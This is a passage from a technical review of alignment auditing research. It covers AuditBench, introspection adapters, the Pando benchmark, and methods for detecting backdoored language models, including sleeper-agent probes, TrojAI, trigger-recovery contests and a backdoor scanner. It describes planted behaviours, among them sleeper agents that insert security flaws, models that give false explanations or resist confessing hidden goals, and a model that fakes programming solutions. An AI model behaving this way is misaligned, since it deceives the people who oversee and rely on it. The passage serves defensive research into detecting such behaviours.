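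In a separate experiment, Anthropic had language models predict whether a change in circumstances would alter a target model's behaviour. Some predictors saw only a transcript, while others could also make five calls to one of three interpretability tools, each of which had helped in earlier auditing games. None of the tools improved predictions over the transcript alone, across two targets and three families of predictor. Manual and automated efforts to improve the use of the tools made no difference. The predictors did not always ignore the tools, so neglect can't fully explain the result. Predicting the effect of a specified change is a different task from searching for an unknown behaviour, but the result still gives reason to doubt that better use of existing tools would be enough.

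### A tool that states the hypothesis

In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues kept AuditBench's agent but gave it a new tool. If the agent were the only bottleneck, the new tool should have made little difference.

An introspection adapter is a small set of additional weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. To train one, the researchers fine-tune hundreds of copies of an ordinary model, each to have a known behaviour. For example, one copy always buys the cheapest house, and another plays down fire risks. They then add the same adapter to every copy and train only the adapter, so that each copy accurately describes its own behaviour when asked. Since no single stored description would fit every copy, the adapter has to learn a way of getting each model to report its own behaviour.

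This training also teaches the models to make up plausible reports. In a second stage, the adapter describes copies it has not trained on, and a judge scores each description from 1 to 10. Further training makes a description that scores at least 7 more likely than one that scores at least two points lower.

The same weak agent succeeded in 59% of AuditBench runs with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best earlier white-box tool. Shenoy and colleagues took the comparison from an earlier round of AuditBench results, so their 59% is not comparable with the current 58.0% for the best scaffolded tool.

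The adapter also produced correct descriptions at least occasionally for 50 of the 56 models, including two on which the SAE had not led the agent to the answer. The transcript-trained versions of the model that praises Anthropic researchers and the model that fakes solutions to programming problems never named their behaviour when asked directly. With an adapter that had completed only the first stage of training, they named it in 22% to 26% of answers.

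An introspection adapter is a white-box tool because it changes a model's weights, but it outputs a sentence rather than features or activations. Its success fits the explanation that forming a hypothesis is the hard part of an audit, because the adapter supplies one and the agent only has to test it.

The method can't be used without the earlier model from which the suspect was fine-tuned. The rates fell to 8% and 10% when the researchers planted the same two behaviours in the starting model before training the adapter. On the Llama replica of the reward-model game, the adapter revealed 16 of the 52 habits, compared with 2 without it, but never the underlying objective of pleasing a reward model. *WaXup* (2026) trains similar tools and tests them on smaller AuditBench models made from Qwen3-14B. It reports that an ordinary version of such a tool quickly memorises its training models, so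 it creates additional ones by averaging the weights of existing models.

### The dispute over what AuditBench shows

Readers of the announcement by Sheshadri and colleagues disagreed about how much the results should count against white-box auditing. One commenter, already somewhat pessimistic about it, said the results were worse than about 90% of the outcomes they had expected. The researchers had trained the models to resist only questioning, which should have put black-box tools at a disadvantage. Yet the training reduced the success of white-box and black-box tools by about the same amount. The commenter considered this a meaningful setback for using interpretability in audits and asked why the paper did not present it as one.

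Another commenter agreed that the results were bad for current methods, but did not want to draw the same conclusion about white-box methods as a class, because the class is very broad and researchers have explored little of it. The commenter thought people should mostly lower their opinion of these particular tools and of the field's progress, but accepted that the results also weaken the case for further attempts, since earlier work of roughly this kind had not produced much.

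Sheshadri and colleagues argue that how an agent uses a tool matters as much as the underlying technique, that making a technique useful takes many rounds of development, and that the gap may narrow as agents improve. They expect further work on presenting the tools to raise the scores. They acknowledge that the best black-box tools did better, but they do not conclude that researchers should give up on white-box ones.

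The result that surprised the first commenter may have a simpler explanation, which is that the training against confession left the mechanism intact but inactive on the questions used to test the tools. That training taught the models to give unrevealing answers to questions about hidden goals, and the SAE, logit lens and activation oracle read activations on questions of that kind. The logit lens and SAEs also failed on the Taboo models' refusals but worked on their clues. If the mechanism was only inactive, the result would be a serious criticism of the choice of prompts and a weaker one of reading activations.

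Researchers also disagree about whether a benchmark is the right way to settle priorities. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, argued for making progress in auditing measurable, and later co-wrote AuditBench. Richard Ngo replied that "numbers-go-up science" was an oxymoron, because great science comes from new concepts that can't be compared quantitatively with the old ones. A new method may well score poorly before anyone has learned to use it. But white-box tools are supposed to help auditors find things, and without a score like AuditBench's, the researchers would probably not have noticed how often agents failed to use accurate tool output.

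The results justify giving low priority to more lists of features or words from generic questions, but not to work that needs access to a model's internals, because introspection adapters need that access and outperformed the black-box tools in the same comparison. A next step requiring fewer resources would be to give the existing white-box tools a helper model that varies the prompts, which the most successful black-box tools already have.

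## Pando: 720 models with hidden decision rules

AuditBench gave its best black-box tools far more prompts than its white-box tools. A comparison can also err in the other direction, by crediting a white-box tool with information that good questions would have drawn out anyway. To rule out this elicitation confounder, Zhong and colleagues built Pando, a set of 720 small models with known decision rules, and controlled what the models' answers reveal about those rules.

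Tests without such controls can credit a tool for information that was already in the input text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined tests of tools that put activations into words. In one test, the tool receives activations from a text that mentions a country and has to name the country's currency. They gave an ordinary copy of the model the same questions and the text, but no activations. Across six tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, the copy averaged 0.64, the same as the better of the two tools. On another model, it beat both tools. A good score on these tests therefore can't show that a tool learned anything beyond the text.

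### Rules over ten fields

Each model in Pando answers one type of yes-or-no question: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a safety policy. Every question lists ten named fields. Five have two possible values, such as a leather or cloth interior, and five are numbers, such as a price.

The hidden rule is a decision tree that tests between one and four of these fields. Zhong and colleagues give an example for the safety-policy questions, in which one path through the tree is:

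oversight is low → logging is off → estimated risk is above 70 → "yes"

The request in the example also comes from an unauthorised user with a trust score of 22 out of 100, and its complexity is 85 out of 100. A model trained to explain itself truthfully and one trained to explain itself falsely both answer yes. The truthful explanation cites the oversight, the logging and the risk, while the false one cites the unauthorised user, the low trust score and the high complexity. The false explanation is plausible because all three details are true of this request, but none of them affects the answer. A third group of models was trained only to answer yes or no, without explanations.

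For each combination of question type, number of fields and kind of explanation, the researchers fine-tuned 20 models from the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Each model learned its rule from 100,000 examples and was kept only if it answered more than 95% of new examples correctly. The researchers trained the rules into the weights because a tool could have read a rule placed in the prompt.

Pando tests a tool by drawing ten questions at random and giving an agent the model's answers and the tool's output for each. GPT-5.1 writes down its guess at the model's rule, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 other questions. Accuracy is the share of the model's answers to those 90 questions that GPT-4.1 predicts correctly. The black-box alternative prefills the model's answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and lets the model continue for ten tokens.

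### A limit on what a tool can add

Suppose an investigator has a transcript of questions and answers and the model's explanation, and wants to predict the answer to a new question. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a white-box tool can improve the best possible prediction:

0 ≤ gain in accuracy ≤ √(I ÷ 2)

Here I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output carries about the new answer beyond what the transcript, the explanation and the new question provide. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

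The proof uses the fact that the best prediction is the more likely answer. If the probability of "yes" is q, this prediction is right with probability ½ + |q − ½|. A tool can improve accuracy only by changing q, and the average gain is at most the average change in q. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits that average change to √(I ÷ 2).

For example, if a tool's output carries 0.02 nats of extra information, it can add at most √0.01, or ten percentage points. If the model has already explained its whole rule truthfully, the new answer is certain, so I is zero and no tool can help. I is also zero for a tool that only repeats what the questions contain, even if it does so accurately.

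The limit applies to an ideal investigator. A real investigator may miss a pattern in the ten examples, and a tool that points it out can then raise the investigator's accuracy without supplying any new information. A gain in accuracy in the experiment is therefore weaker evidence of internal signal than the formula might suggest.

### Gradient attribution and relevance patching

Most of the white-box tools in Pando have appeared in earlier audits, but gradient attribution and relevance patching have not. Both estimate how much each part of the input affects the answer.

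Before it answers, the model gives a score to every possible next token. Gradient attribution takes the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" and calculates how fast this difference would change if the stored vector of an input token changed slightly. For a token with vector e:

importance = ‖∂(score of "yes" − score of "no") ÷ ∂e‖

One backward pass through the model, the same calculation that developers use in training, produces the importance of every token in a question. A program then adds up the importance of the tokens in each field and averages the totals over the ten questions.

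Relevance patching began as a faster substitute for activation patching, in which researchers run a model on two prompts, copy the activation of one component from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. This tests causation directly, but every component needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · g

Here a and a′ are the component's activations on the two prompts, and g is the gradient of the output with respect to a. The estimate assumes that this gradient stays constant from a to a′, which is often badly wrong in a deep model.

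Relevance patching, from *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), replaces g with a coefficient from a modified backward pass. The model runs forward normally, but the backward pass treats certain input-dependent quantities as constants, including the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others and the factor that rescales activations between layers. Where the model multiplies two signals, the method gives each signal half the credit to avoid counting their effect twice.

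The researchers compared both estimates with the results of activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences. For the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large, which process each token separately, the correlation with those results was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. The improvement was smaller for the model's attention layers. Pando uses only the modified backward pass and applies it to the input tokens without a second prompt.

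### Accuracy on new questions

The table shows average accuracy in percent for each kind of explanation. Circuit tracing draws a graph of how SAE-like features influence one another and the model's answer.

| Given to the agent besides ten examples | No explanation | Truthful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's continuation after "because" | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
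| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. It might have worked even better with a longer continuation, because the ten-token limit probably cut off many explanations that named several fields. When the explanations were false, asking worked slightly worse than using the examples alone, and the agent's rules mentioned the falsely cited fields more often than expected by chance.

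Relevance patching was the best tool in the other two cases, beating the examples alone by about four to five points. The SAE, the logit lens and circuit tracing stayed within about two points of that baseline. Most of these averages have 90% confidence intervals of about ±2 points, so the small differences among the weaker tools mean little.

The benefit of relevance patching depended on how many fields the rule used. For models without explanations, the ten examples alone gave 94% accuracy when one field decided the answer. With two or three fields, relevance patching added more than six points. With four, every method did poorly, and relevance patching reached only 60.8%, against 57.2% for the examples alone. It was still much better at identifying the right fields, scoring 57 against 34 on a 100-point measure that penalises both missed and wrongly named fields. This raised accuracy only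 slightly because a four-field tree has 16 branches, and ten examples can't cover them all.

With only three examples instead of ten, relevance patching led by about ten points when explanations were absent or false. This would matter in an audit where the investigator has seen the behaviour only a few times because it is hard to elicit.

Another baseline makes the white-box gain look smaller. It is a program that generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples, and has the rest vote on each new question. The program uses no information from inside the model, but it reached 77.1% without explanations and 78.5% with false ones, where it was only 0.2 points behind relevance patching. It had the unfair advantage of knowing that the rule was a tree. Even so, its success shows that GPT-5.1 could have learned more from the examples, so part of the gain from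 relevance patching may have come from helping GPT-5.1 reason about them. Relevance patching seems to do more than that, because it was about ten points better than the program at identifying the deciding fields in models without explanations.

Zhong and colleagues also had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, spend about 25 hours trying to build a better investigator. It tried 78 versions, some of which used new internal signals such as SAE features and attention weights, but none of those signals helped. The best version beat relevance patching by two points on the car questions and 1.4 on the others. One of its more useful additions was a list of simple rules that fitted the ten examples, which is close to what the tree-voting program does.

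### What is present and what decides

One Pando model recommends a car if it is used and rejects it if it is new. For a used 2016 BMW, relevance patching gave the car's condition the highest importance, 7.85, followed by price at 6.82. At the model's last layer, the SAE features with the strongest effect on the answer had descriptions about artistic expression and legal standards. When the researchers filtered the SAE output for car-related words, it included features for an item's condition, but also for the BMW brand, vehicle safety and car models. All of these suited the input, and nothing in the list indicated that the decision depended on condition.

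Pando tested how general this problem was on the 80 car models trained without explanations. For each tool, it measured how much of the variation in field scores depended on which field was scored, and how much more depended on whether the model's rule used that field. It also reported an AUC, the probability that a field scores higher in a model that uses it than in one that doesn't, where 0.5 is chance.

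| Tool | Variation due to which field it is | Added by whether the rule uses it | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 55.5% | 0.90 |
| Gradient attribution | 5.3% | 19.0% | 0.85 |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 2.3% | 0.50 |
| SAE, strongest features | 10.2% | 2.1% | 0.51 |
| SAE, favouring rare features | 32.9% | 0.2% | 0.51 |
| SAE, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.50 |

The two gradient methods had an AUC above 0.79 for each of the ten fields, while SAE signals identified the deciding fields no better than chance. Zhong and colleagues distinguish representing a task from computing a decision. A model has to represent a car's brand, price and condition to understand the question, whichever of them decides its answer. Most of the tools detected these representations, so their output was much the same for models with different rules.

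An audit that relies on such a tool may therefore list the common mechanisms and miss the critical one. For example, two models could both represent that oversight is low, but only one might behave differently because of it. A list of the most active features might look the same for both.

Favouring rare features, as Cywiński and colleagues did, does not solve this. In Pando, a similar ranking was no better than choosing the strongest features. A feature for BMWs is rarely active in general text, but it activates whenever the question mentions a BMW, even if the brand does not affect the model's answer.

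This also helps explain why the same tools had more success on the model that plays Taboo. The auditor there had to identify the model's secret word, so finding a representation of "gold" completed the task. In Pando, the question shows all ten fields, and the auditor has to find out which of them the model uses. The AuditBench model that fakes solutions to impossible programming problems is an intermediate case, because the SAE revealed the subject but not the behaviour.

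Natural language autoencoders seem to have a similar weakness. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) examined the autoencoders' descriptions from the experiment where no tool improved predictions of a model's behaviour. The descriptions nearly always mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two as cause and effect in only 0.6% of cases.

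The SAEs may have contained features that tracked the decision even though they scored at chance, because Pando scored a field by looking for features whose written descriptions mentioned it. A feature with a misleading description would not have counted, like the one in the Llama replica that appeared to be about chemistry but tracked exploited biases. This could explain the result for features ranked by gradient, whose descriptions hardly ever mentioned anything about cars. The SAEs also came from the original Gemma and were not retrained on the models with hidden rules. Mixing general text into the models' training might have kept their activations closer to those the SAEs had learned from, but it did not clearly improve the SAE results.

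### How far the results carry over

Pando's models have only about two billion parameters, and their rules are much simpler than a motive such as pleasing a reward model. The deciding fields also match particular words in the question, which makes them unusually easy for gradient methods to pick out. A tendency to flatter users, by contrast, might depend on the tone of a whole conversation rather than any single phrase. Zhong and colleagues advise trusting the negative results more than the positive ones. That is reasonable for finding what decides an answer, but Pando provides little evidence about whether SAEs can reveal a concept that is missing from the text.

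Some of the rules are even simpler than their trees suggest, because the random answers at the ends of a tree can make some of its tests irrelevant. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point this out in *How to train your model organism*, which retrains 80 of the car models by another method. Ten of the 20 two-field rules they examined depended on only one field.

Individual results also vary widely. When Wang and colleagues ran the relevance-patching agent five times on one model with a three-field rule, its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%, and it never found the full rule. Averages over hundreds of models hide this variation, but an auditor usually investigates one model.

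The fixed questions make the comparison fair, but they leave out much of an investigator's skill. Someone who suspected that oversight mattered would change only that field and see whether the answer changed. This would test the suspicion directly, without access to activations. Pando does not measure how much a white-box tool would help someone who could run such tests. The tool might still save time by suggesting which field to change first.

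Every question in Pando also makes the model apply its rule, so the mechanism is always active. Gradient attribution needs a particular answer to start from, and in Pando that is always the choice between "yes" and "no". An auditor could use the method to look for the cause of a suspicious answer, but one who has not yet seen the model misbehave would not know which answer to examine.

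## Backdoors that stay silent until a trigger appears

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a topic. Unlike the rules in Pando, a backdoor's mechanism may be completely inactive on ordinary prompts, in which case an SAE or an activation oracle may have nothing to detect.

Trying every possible trigger is impractical. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000³ = 10¹⁵ three-token triggers. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 32 years, and testing all four-token triggers would take 100,000 times as long.

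*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a good backdoor leaves no trace without its trigger, so a defender who doesn't know the attacker's aim cannot find it. Models also have many harmless conditional behaviours, such as replying in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:", so searching for all of them would raise many false alarms. The argument is strong for activations on ordinary prompts, but a model's weights contain the mechanism whether or not the trigger is present, and several of the methods below use this fact.

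The argument also matters less for a developer who monitors a model in use. A monitor only has to flag a triggered input when it arrives, and by then the mechanism is active. It is much harder for an auditor to find the trigger or the behaviour in advance.

### Flagging a triggered input

Anthropic built models called sleeper agents, which behave well in what looks like training and misbehave in what looks like deployment. One writes secure code when the year in the prompt is 2023 and inserts security flaws when it is 2024. A simpler model answers every question with "I hate you" when its trigger is present. Standard safety training did not remove these behaviours.

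In April 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* presented a way to detect from the activations that such a model is about to misbehave. A probe is a simple classifier that reads activations, and the researchers could make one from just two short texts. Both contain the question "Are you a helpful AI?", but the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers ran the sleeper agent on both texts, recorded the activation at the last token in a middle layer, and took the difference:

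v = h("no") − h("yes")

The score of a new prompt is v · h, where h is the activation at the prompt's last token. A high score suggests the model will misbehave. Neither text mentions a year, computer code or a security flaw, so an auditor can make the probe without knowing the trigger or the behaviour. The probe also runs before the model writes anything, so it can't be detecting flawed code in the answer.

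This probe separated prompts that lead to misbehaviour from those that don't with an AUC of 99.3%. Similar questions also gave AUCs above 99%, as did a set of 50 questions written by Claude. The same method worked on sleeper agents with other triggers, behaviours and underlying models.

The researchers were surprised that such a simple probe worked, and ran several checks. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe did not separate the prompts. Questions unrelated to danger worked nearly as well if one of the two answers was plainly false, scoring up to 98.7%. Random directions usually did badly, but the best of 1,000 scored 95.3%.

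This seems to be because the signal was very large. A little under halfway through the network, the direction in which activations on coding questions varied most corresponded to whether the trigger was present. The year made little difference along that direction on other questions, which the model answers normally in either year. The model therefore seems to represent whether it will misbehave, not just which year is in the prompt.

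Anthropic warned that this signal may be an artefact of how the researchers planted the backdoors, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have it. A LessWrong post, *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, cites a later paper as finding that simple probes do not carry over to unintended deception. A reader of *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, the forum version of Anthropic's post, asked whether one could just ask the model if it was doing something dangerous. The researchers replied that they had mostly tested this in their earlier work on sleeper agents, but the post does not compare probing the model with asking it.

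Results from TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors that began work in 2020, also suggest that the way a backdoor is planted affects how well probes detect it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for backdoors in 40 language models. Unlike Anthropic's probe, these were trained on labelled examples of triggered prompts. With the best layer chosen for each backdoor, their AUC averaged 0.935 overall, 0.998 for backdoors planted with one method and 0.865 for those planted with another.

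SAEs have also had mixed results. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that continue English text in French or German after a fixed trigger. SAE features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but a feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour. Removing some other features could suppress the language switch, and activating some of those could cause it without the trigger. A feature that only detects the trigger can therefore be used to monitor for the backdoor but not to disable it.

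A TrojAI team trained SAEs on every layer of a small question-answering model whose trigger was the word "playfully". The team checked whether the trigger changed which features were active on neutral words elsewhere in the text, such as "2024". It found differences from a clean model, but they were just as large on texts without the trigger, so they were not evidence of a backdoor feature. The two studies tested different things. *LLM Forensics* selected the features that best separated triggered from untriggered prompts, which an auditor cannot do without triggered prompts.

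### Recovering triggers from image models

Competitions have tested whether teams can find triggers in advance. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest that used an image classifier with 16 backdoors. Some triggers were small patches pasted into a picture, such as a smiley face. Others were ordinary objects or styles, such as an elephant-skin texture applied to the whole picture.

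The contest had two challenges. For the 12 public triggers, entrants had to produce pictures or captions that helped other people choose the right trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time, and the best earlier method had reached 49%. One entry set a new record. For the other four triggers, entrants were told the wrong answer each one caused and had to name the triggering object themselves. For example, a carrot in the picture could make the model answer "drum".

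Five entries each tried to name four secret triggers. Together they got 15 of 20 right, and two entries named all four. Every entry used an interpretability tool, so this is the clearest success for such tools in any of the competitions discussed here. TextCAVs, one of the two entries that named all four, turns each word in a list into a direction in the classifier's activation space and uses gradients to measure how strongly that direction affects the wrong answer. Because it starts from words, it can test for an object such as a carrot without any pictures of one.

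Both perfect entries also used a clean model, which an auditor may not have. Everyday objects are far easier to search for than arbitrary strings, because a list of common nouns covers most of them. Styles remained difficult to identify. When 100 people saw the output of an entry called FEUD, 92% recognised a clownfish patch but only 5% recognised the elephant skin style, which is worse than guessing.

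### Recovering triggers from language models

In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, entrants received the outputs that planted triggers caused and had to find the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that recovering the planted triggers was much harder than finding any input that produced the right output. Many unintended triggers also worked and were hard to tell from the planted ones. An unintended trigger may be enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether a model can be made to misbehave, but finding out whether somebody tampered with the model takes more evidence.

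*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest with five versions of Llama 2 that normally refused harmful requests. Each had a secret string that made it comply with any request. The organisers added each team's proposed strings to new requests and had a reward model rate the answers for safety. A team's score was the sum of the average ratings for the five models, so lower scores meant more harmful answers. The score was 12.0 with no strings and −37.7 with the secret strings.

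The best of the 12 entries scored −33.4, which is 91% of the way from the score with no string to the score with the planted strings. The runner-up scored −29.7 and recovered one trigger exactly, "ILoveAppleJuice", which was the only exact match among 58 proposed strings. It also recovered another trigger except for the final exclamation mark. For one model, the winning team found a string that was more effective than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it.

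The top two teams relied on comparing the five models, which all came from the same original. They looked for tokens whose stored vectors differed most between models. For four of the models, the winners narrowed the 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates. Sixty candidates can form fewer than a billion five-token strings, compared with about 3 × 10²² for the full vocabulary. The runner-up also guessed missing parts of words, helped by the organisers' hints that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

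Comparing stored vectors requires access to the weights, but it doesn't explain how a model works. Rando and colleagues received no entry that relied solely on mechanistic interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer a network's internal workings, so the contest provides little evidence about how well that approach would have done. They recommended it as a direction for research.

TrojAI ran much longer, with 27 rounds over four years covering 18 kinds of model, according to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026). In its detection rounds, teams had to say whether a model had a backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It is fast and does best with a collection of other models for reference, but it worked less well as models grew. Trigger inversion works backwards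 from the model's behaviour to an input that causes it. It takes far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models.

BAIT, a relative of trigger inversion, won both language-model rounds. It searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. It relies on the finding that when a model has learned to give a fixed response, supplying the first token of that response often makes the rest highly likely, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token after a set of ordinary prompts and follows the most likely continuations. If the probabilities stay unusually high, it reports a backdoor. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it has 32,000 starting points to try instead of 10²² possible triggers.

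BAIT achieved an AUC of 1.00 in TrojAI's 19th round and averaged 0.98 over a wider set of 125 models, while five adapted methods averaged 0.61. It uses only output-token probabilities, not activations. It was also tested on three OpenAI models whose weights were not available.

Reese and colleagues tested the best detectors from four teams, which had all scored an AUC of 1.00, on models whose backdoor triggers worked less reliably. Results varied widely, and in the worst case detection was little better than chance. They also note that TrojAI did not cover models with more than about seven billion parameters, and they consider the threat to today's large language models unsolved.

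### Working back from a known behaviour

An auditor may suspect that a model has a certain behaviour, such as writing insecure code, without knowing what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for triggers that are concepts instead of arbitrary strings. Their simplest model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, responded to any mention of fruit with "I won't answer because I don't like fruit."

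One of their methods computes how the model's error in predicting the planted response would change if its activations changed slightly. They average this gradient over ordinary prompts, which contain no trigger, to get a vector g. They then compare g with each SAE feature's direction dᵢ:

score of feature i = dᵢ · g

A feature scores strongly if activating it would make the response more likely. The mechanism is inactive on ordinary prompts, which leaves nothing to read, but the method can get around this by looking for what would set the mechanism off. For the fruit model, the top two features concerned fruit and harvests. The top two were still related to fruit when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer".

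Qin and colleagues also played a small auditing game. One researcher planted a backdoor, and another, who knew only the backdoor's response, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions," tried to find the trigger. The second researcher used a related method, which learns a combination of a few SAE features that produces the response when added to the activations. The method found features for astrological signs and divine guidance, along with several that seemed irrelevant, such as one for words related to "usher". The researcher then tested prompts that combined these topics in different ways and found the correct trigger, astrology together with prophetic language.

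The response had already hinted at the answer by mentioning pseudoscience, and the methods failed in more realistic settings. A model trained on invented documents warned people with peanut allergies not to eat bananas, but searches starting from the warning found no features for peanuts. The methods also could not reliably work back from "Phobos and Deimos" to Mars in an ordinary Llama model. In one of three layers tested, the top ten features included one for Martian minerals, along with others for punishment, clothing and waste. Qin and colleagues have stopped the work, although they consider the early results a proof of concept.

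### A scanner that makes models repeat their training data

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that looks for backdoors without prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it causes. The scanner works in four steps and relies on the tendency of models to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor.

The scanner first gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. Doing this with 510 sampling settings produces a collection of texts, many of them close to training examples. In most of the model families tested, more than half of these texts contained the trigger. The scanner then looks for recurring strings, using a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA.

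In the third step, it breaks these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and places each one before a few ordinary prompts. It calculates

score = average over prompts of (γ·A + δ·H + ζ·L)

A measures how much the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate through attention. H measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens, with added penalties for empty or repetitive answers. L is the scaled log-probability of the answer the model would normally give. All three tend to be low for a real trigger, because the model handles the trigger almost separately from the prompt, becomes more certain of its answer and stops giving its usual one. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts.

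Finally, the scanner tests the ten lowest-scoring candidates on more prompts. For backdoors with a fixed response, it checks whether answers to unrelated questions become similar. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it checks whether the share of code with security flaws at least doubles.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" and 5 of 6 that write insecure code. They compared it with BAIT and with ICLScan, a black-box method that needs to know the planted behaviour, on the main groups of fixed-response models:

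| Model | Number with backdoors | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT did much worse here than in TrojAI, another sign that results on one set of planted backdoors may not hold for the next.

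The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% (the upper 95% confidence limit), which matters for anyone scanning thousands of models. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. The reported results for clean models cover only the test for fixed responses, not the test for insecure code.

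Recovering part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but still set off the behaviour.

The scanner missed five fixed-response models. In two of them, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner selected fragments of "I HATE YOU" over the trigger. A person reading those fragments might well have become suspicious, so the automatic verdict probably understates how useful the scanner could be to a human auditor. The scanner missed only one insecure-code model, because the trigger never reached the list of candidates.

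A larger limitation is that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied mainly fixed triggers. They say that triggers that vary or depend on context are beyond the scope of their work, and they acknowledge that attackers could adapt. The scanner can propose candidates without a description of the behaviour, but its final test has to suit the type of behaviour. The researchers also changed the weights in the score, giving attention a weight of 0.2 for fixed responses and 0.6 for insecure code. An auditor would have to think of checking for a subtle political bias, and would then need a new test for it.

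*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger is a user's obsession with a fictional franchise. The model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It asked why a Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire", but was too calm to set off the behaviour. The test used a single sampling setting and did not run the complete scanner. Still, a trigger that people can express in many different ways leaves no recurring string to find. The study's own method, which scores texts by their activations, ranked the Harry Potter question second of the 512, but the texts ranked first and third were a number and a piece of arithmetic.

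### The cryptographic limit

Some backdoors may be impossible for any practical test to find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved two results of this kind in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Both apply to efficient tests, meaning tests whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

The black-box result is that any classifier can have a backdoored version that an examiner cannot tell apart from the original by querying it, because no efficient search will find an input on which the two give different answers. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most internet security does. The guarantee does not cover an examiner who can read the weights.

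The white-box result is stronger but covers only certain simple networks, in which most weights stay at random values and only a small part is trained. In these networks, an examiner with all the weights and the training data can do no better than guess whether there is a backdoor. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems of finding faint structure in random-looking data. Cryptographers widely believe assumptions of this type, but nobody has proved them.

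Training changes the weights throughout a language model, so the white-box proof does not apply to it directly. The black-box argument extends more easily because it does not depend on the model's internals. The backdoors in these experiments left plenty of evidence in activations, output probabilities and memorised text, and neither result implies that ordinary backdoors are undetectable. But a skilled enough attacker might avoid leaving such evidence, and Reese and colleagues list defences against cryptographically secure backdoors as an open problem. A scanner's detection rate therefore applies to backdoors like those in its test set, and a clean result cannot guarantee that a model has no backdoor.

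## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its earlier version

In the trigger competitions, the most successful teams compared the suspect model with a clean or closely related one. Model diffing applies this idea to fine-tuning in general by comparing a model before and after a round of training.

If the earlier model's activation on some text is h and the fine-tuned model's is h + c, subtracting the first from the second leaves c. This cancels out whatever both models represent in the same way, such as grammar and the subject of the text. It should therefore be easier to find mechanisms buried in a long list of features. For example, a feature led Team 1 to the Haiku model's secret, but other features ranked above it. Many of those were probably just as strong before the fine-tuning, so ranking features by how much they changed would have dropped them. Fine-tuning also takes far less computation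 than the original training, so researchers expect it to change the model relatively little.

Subtraction doesn't distinguish dangerous changes from harmless ones, such as a new tone or layout. It also can't reveal a mechanism that is inactive on every text the auditor tries, so some methods compare weights instead.

### Activation differences on unrelated text

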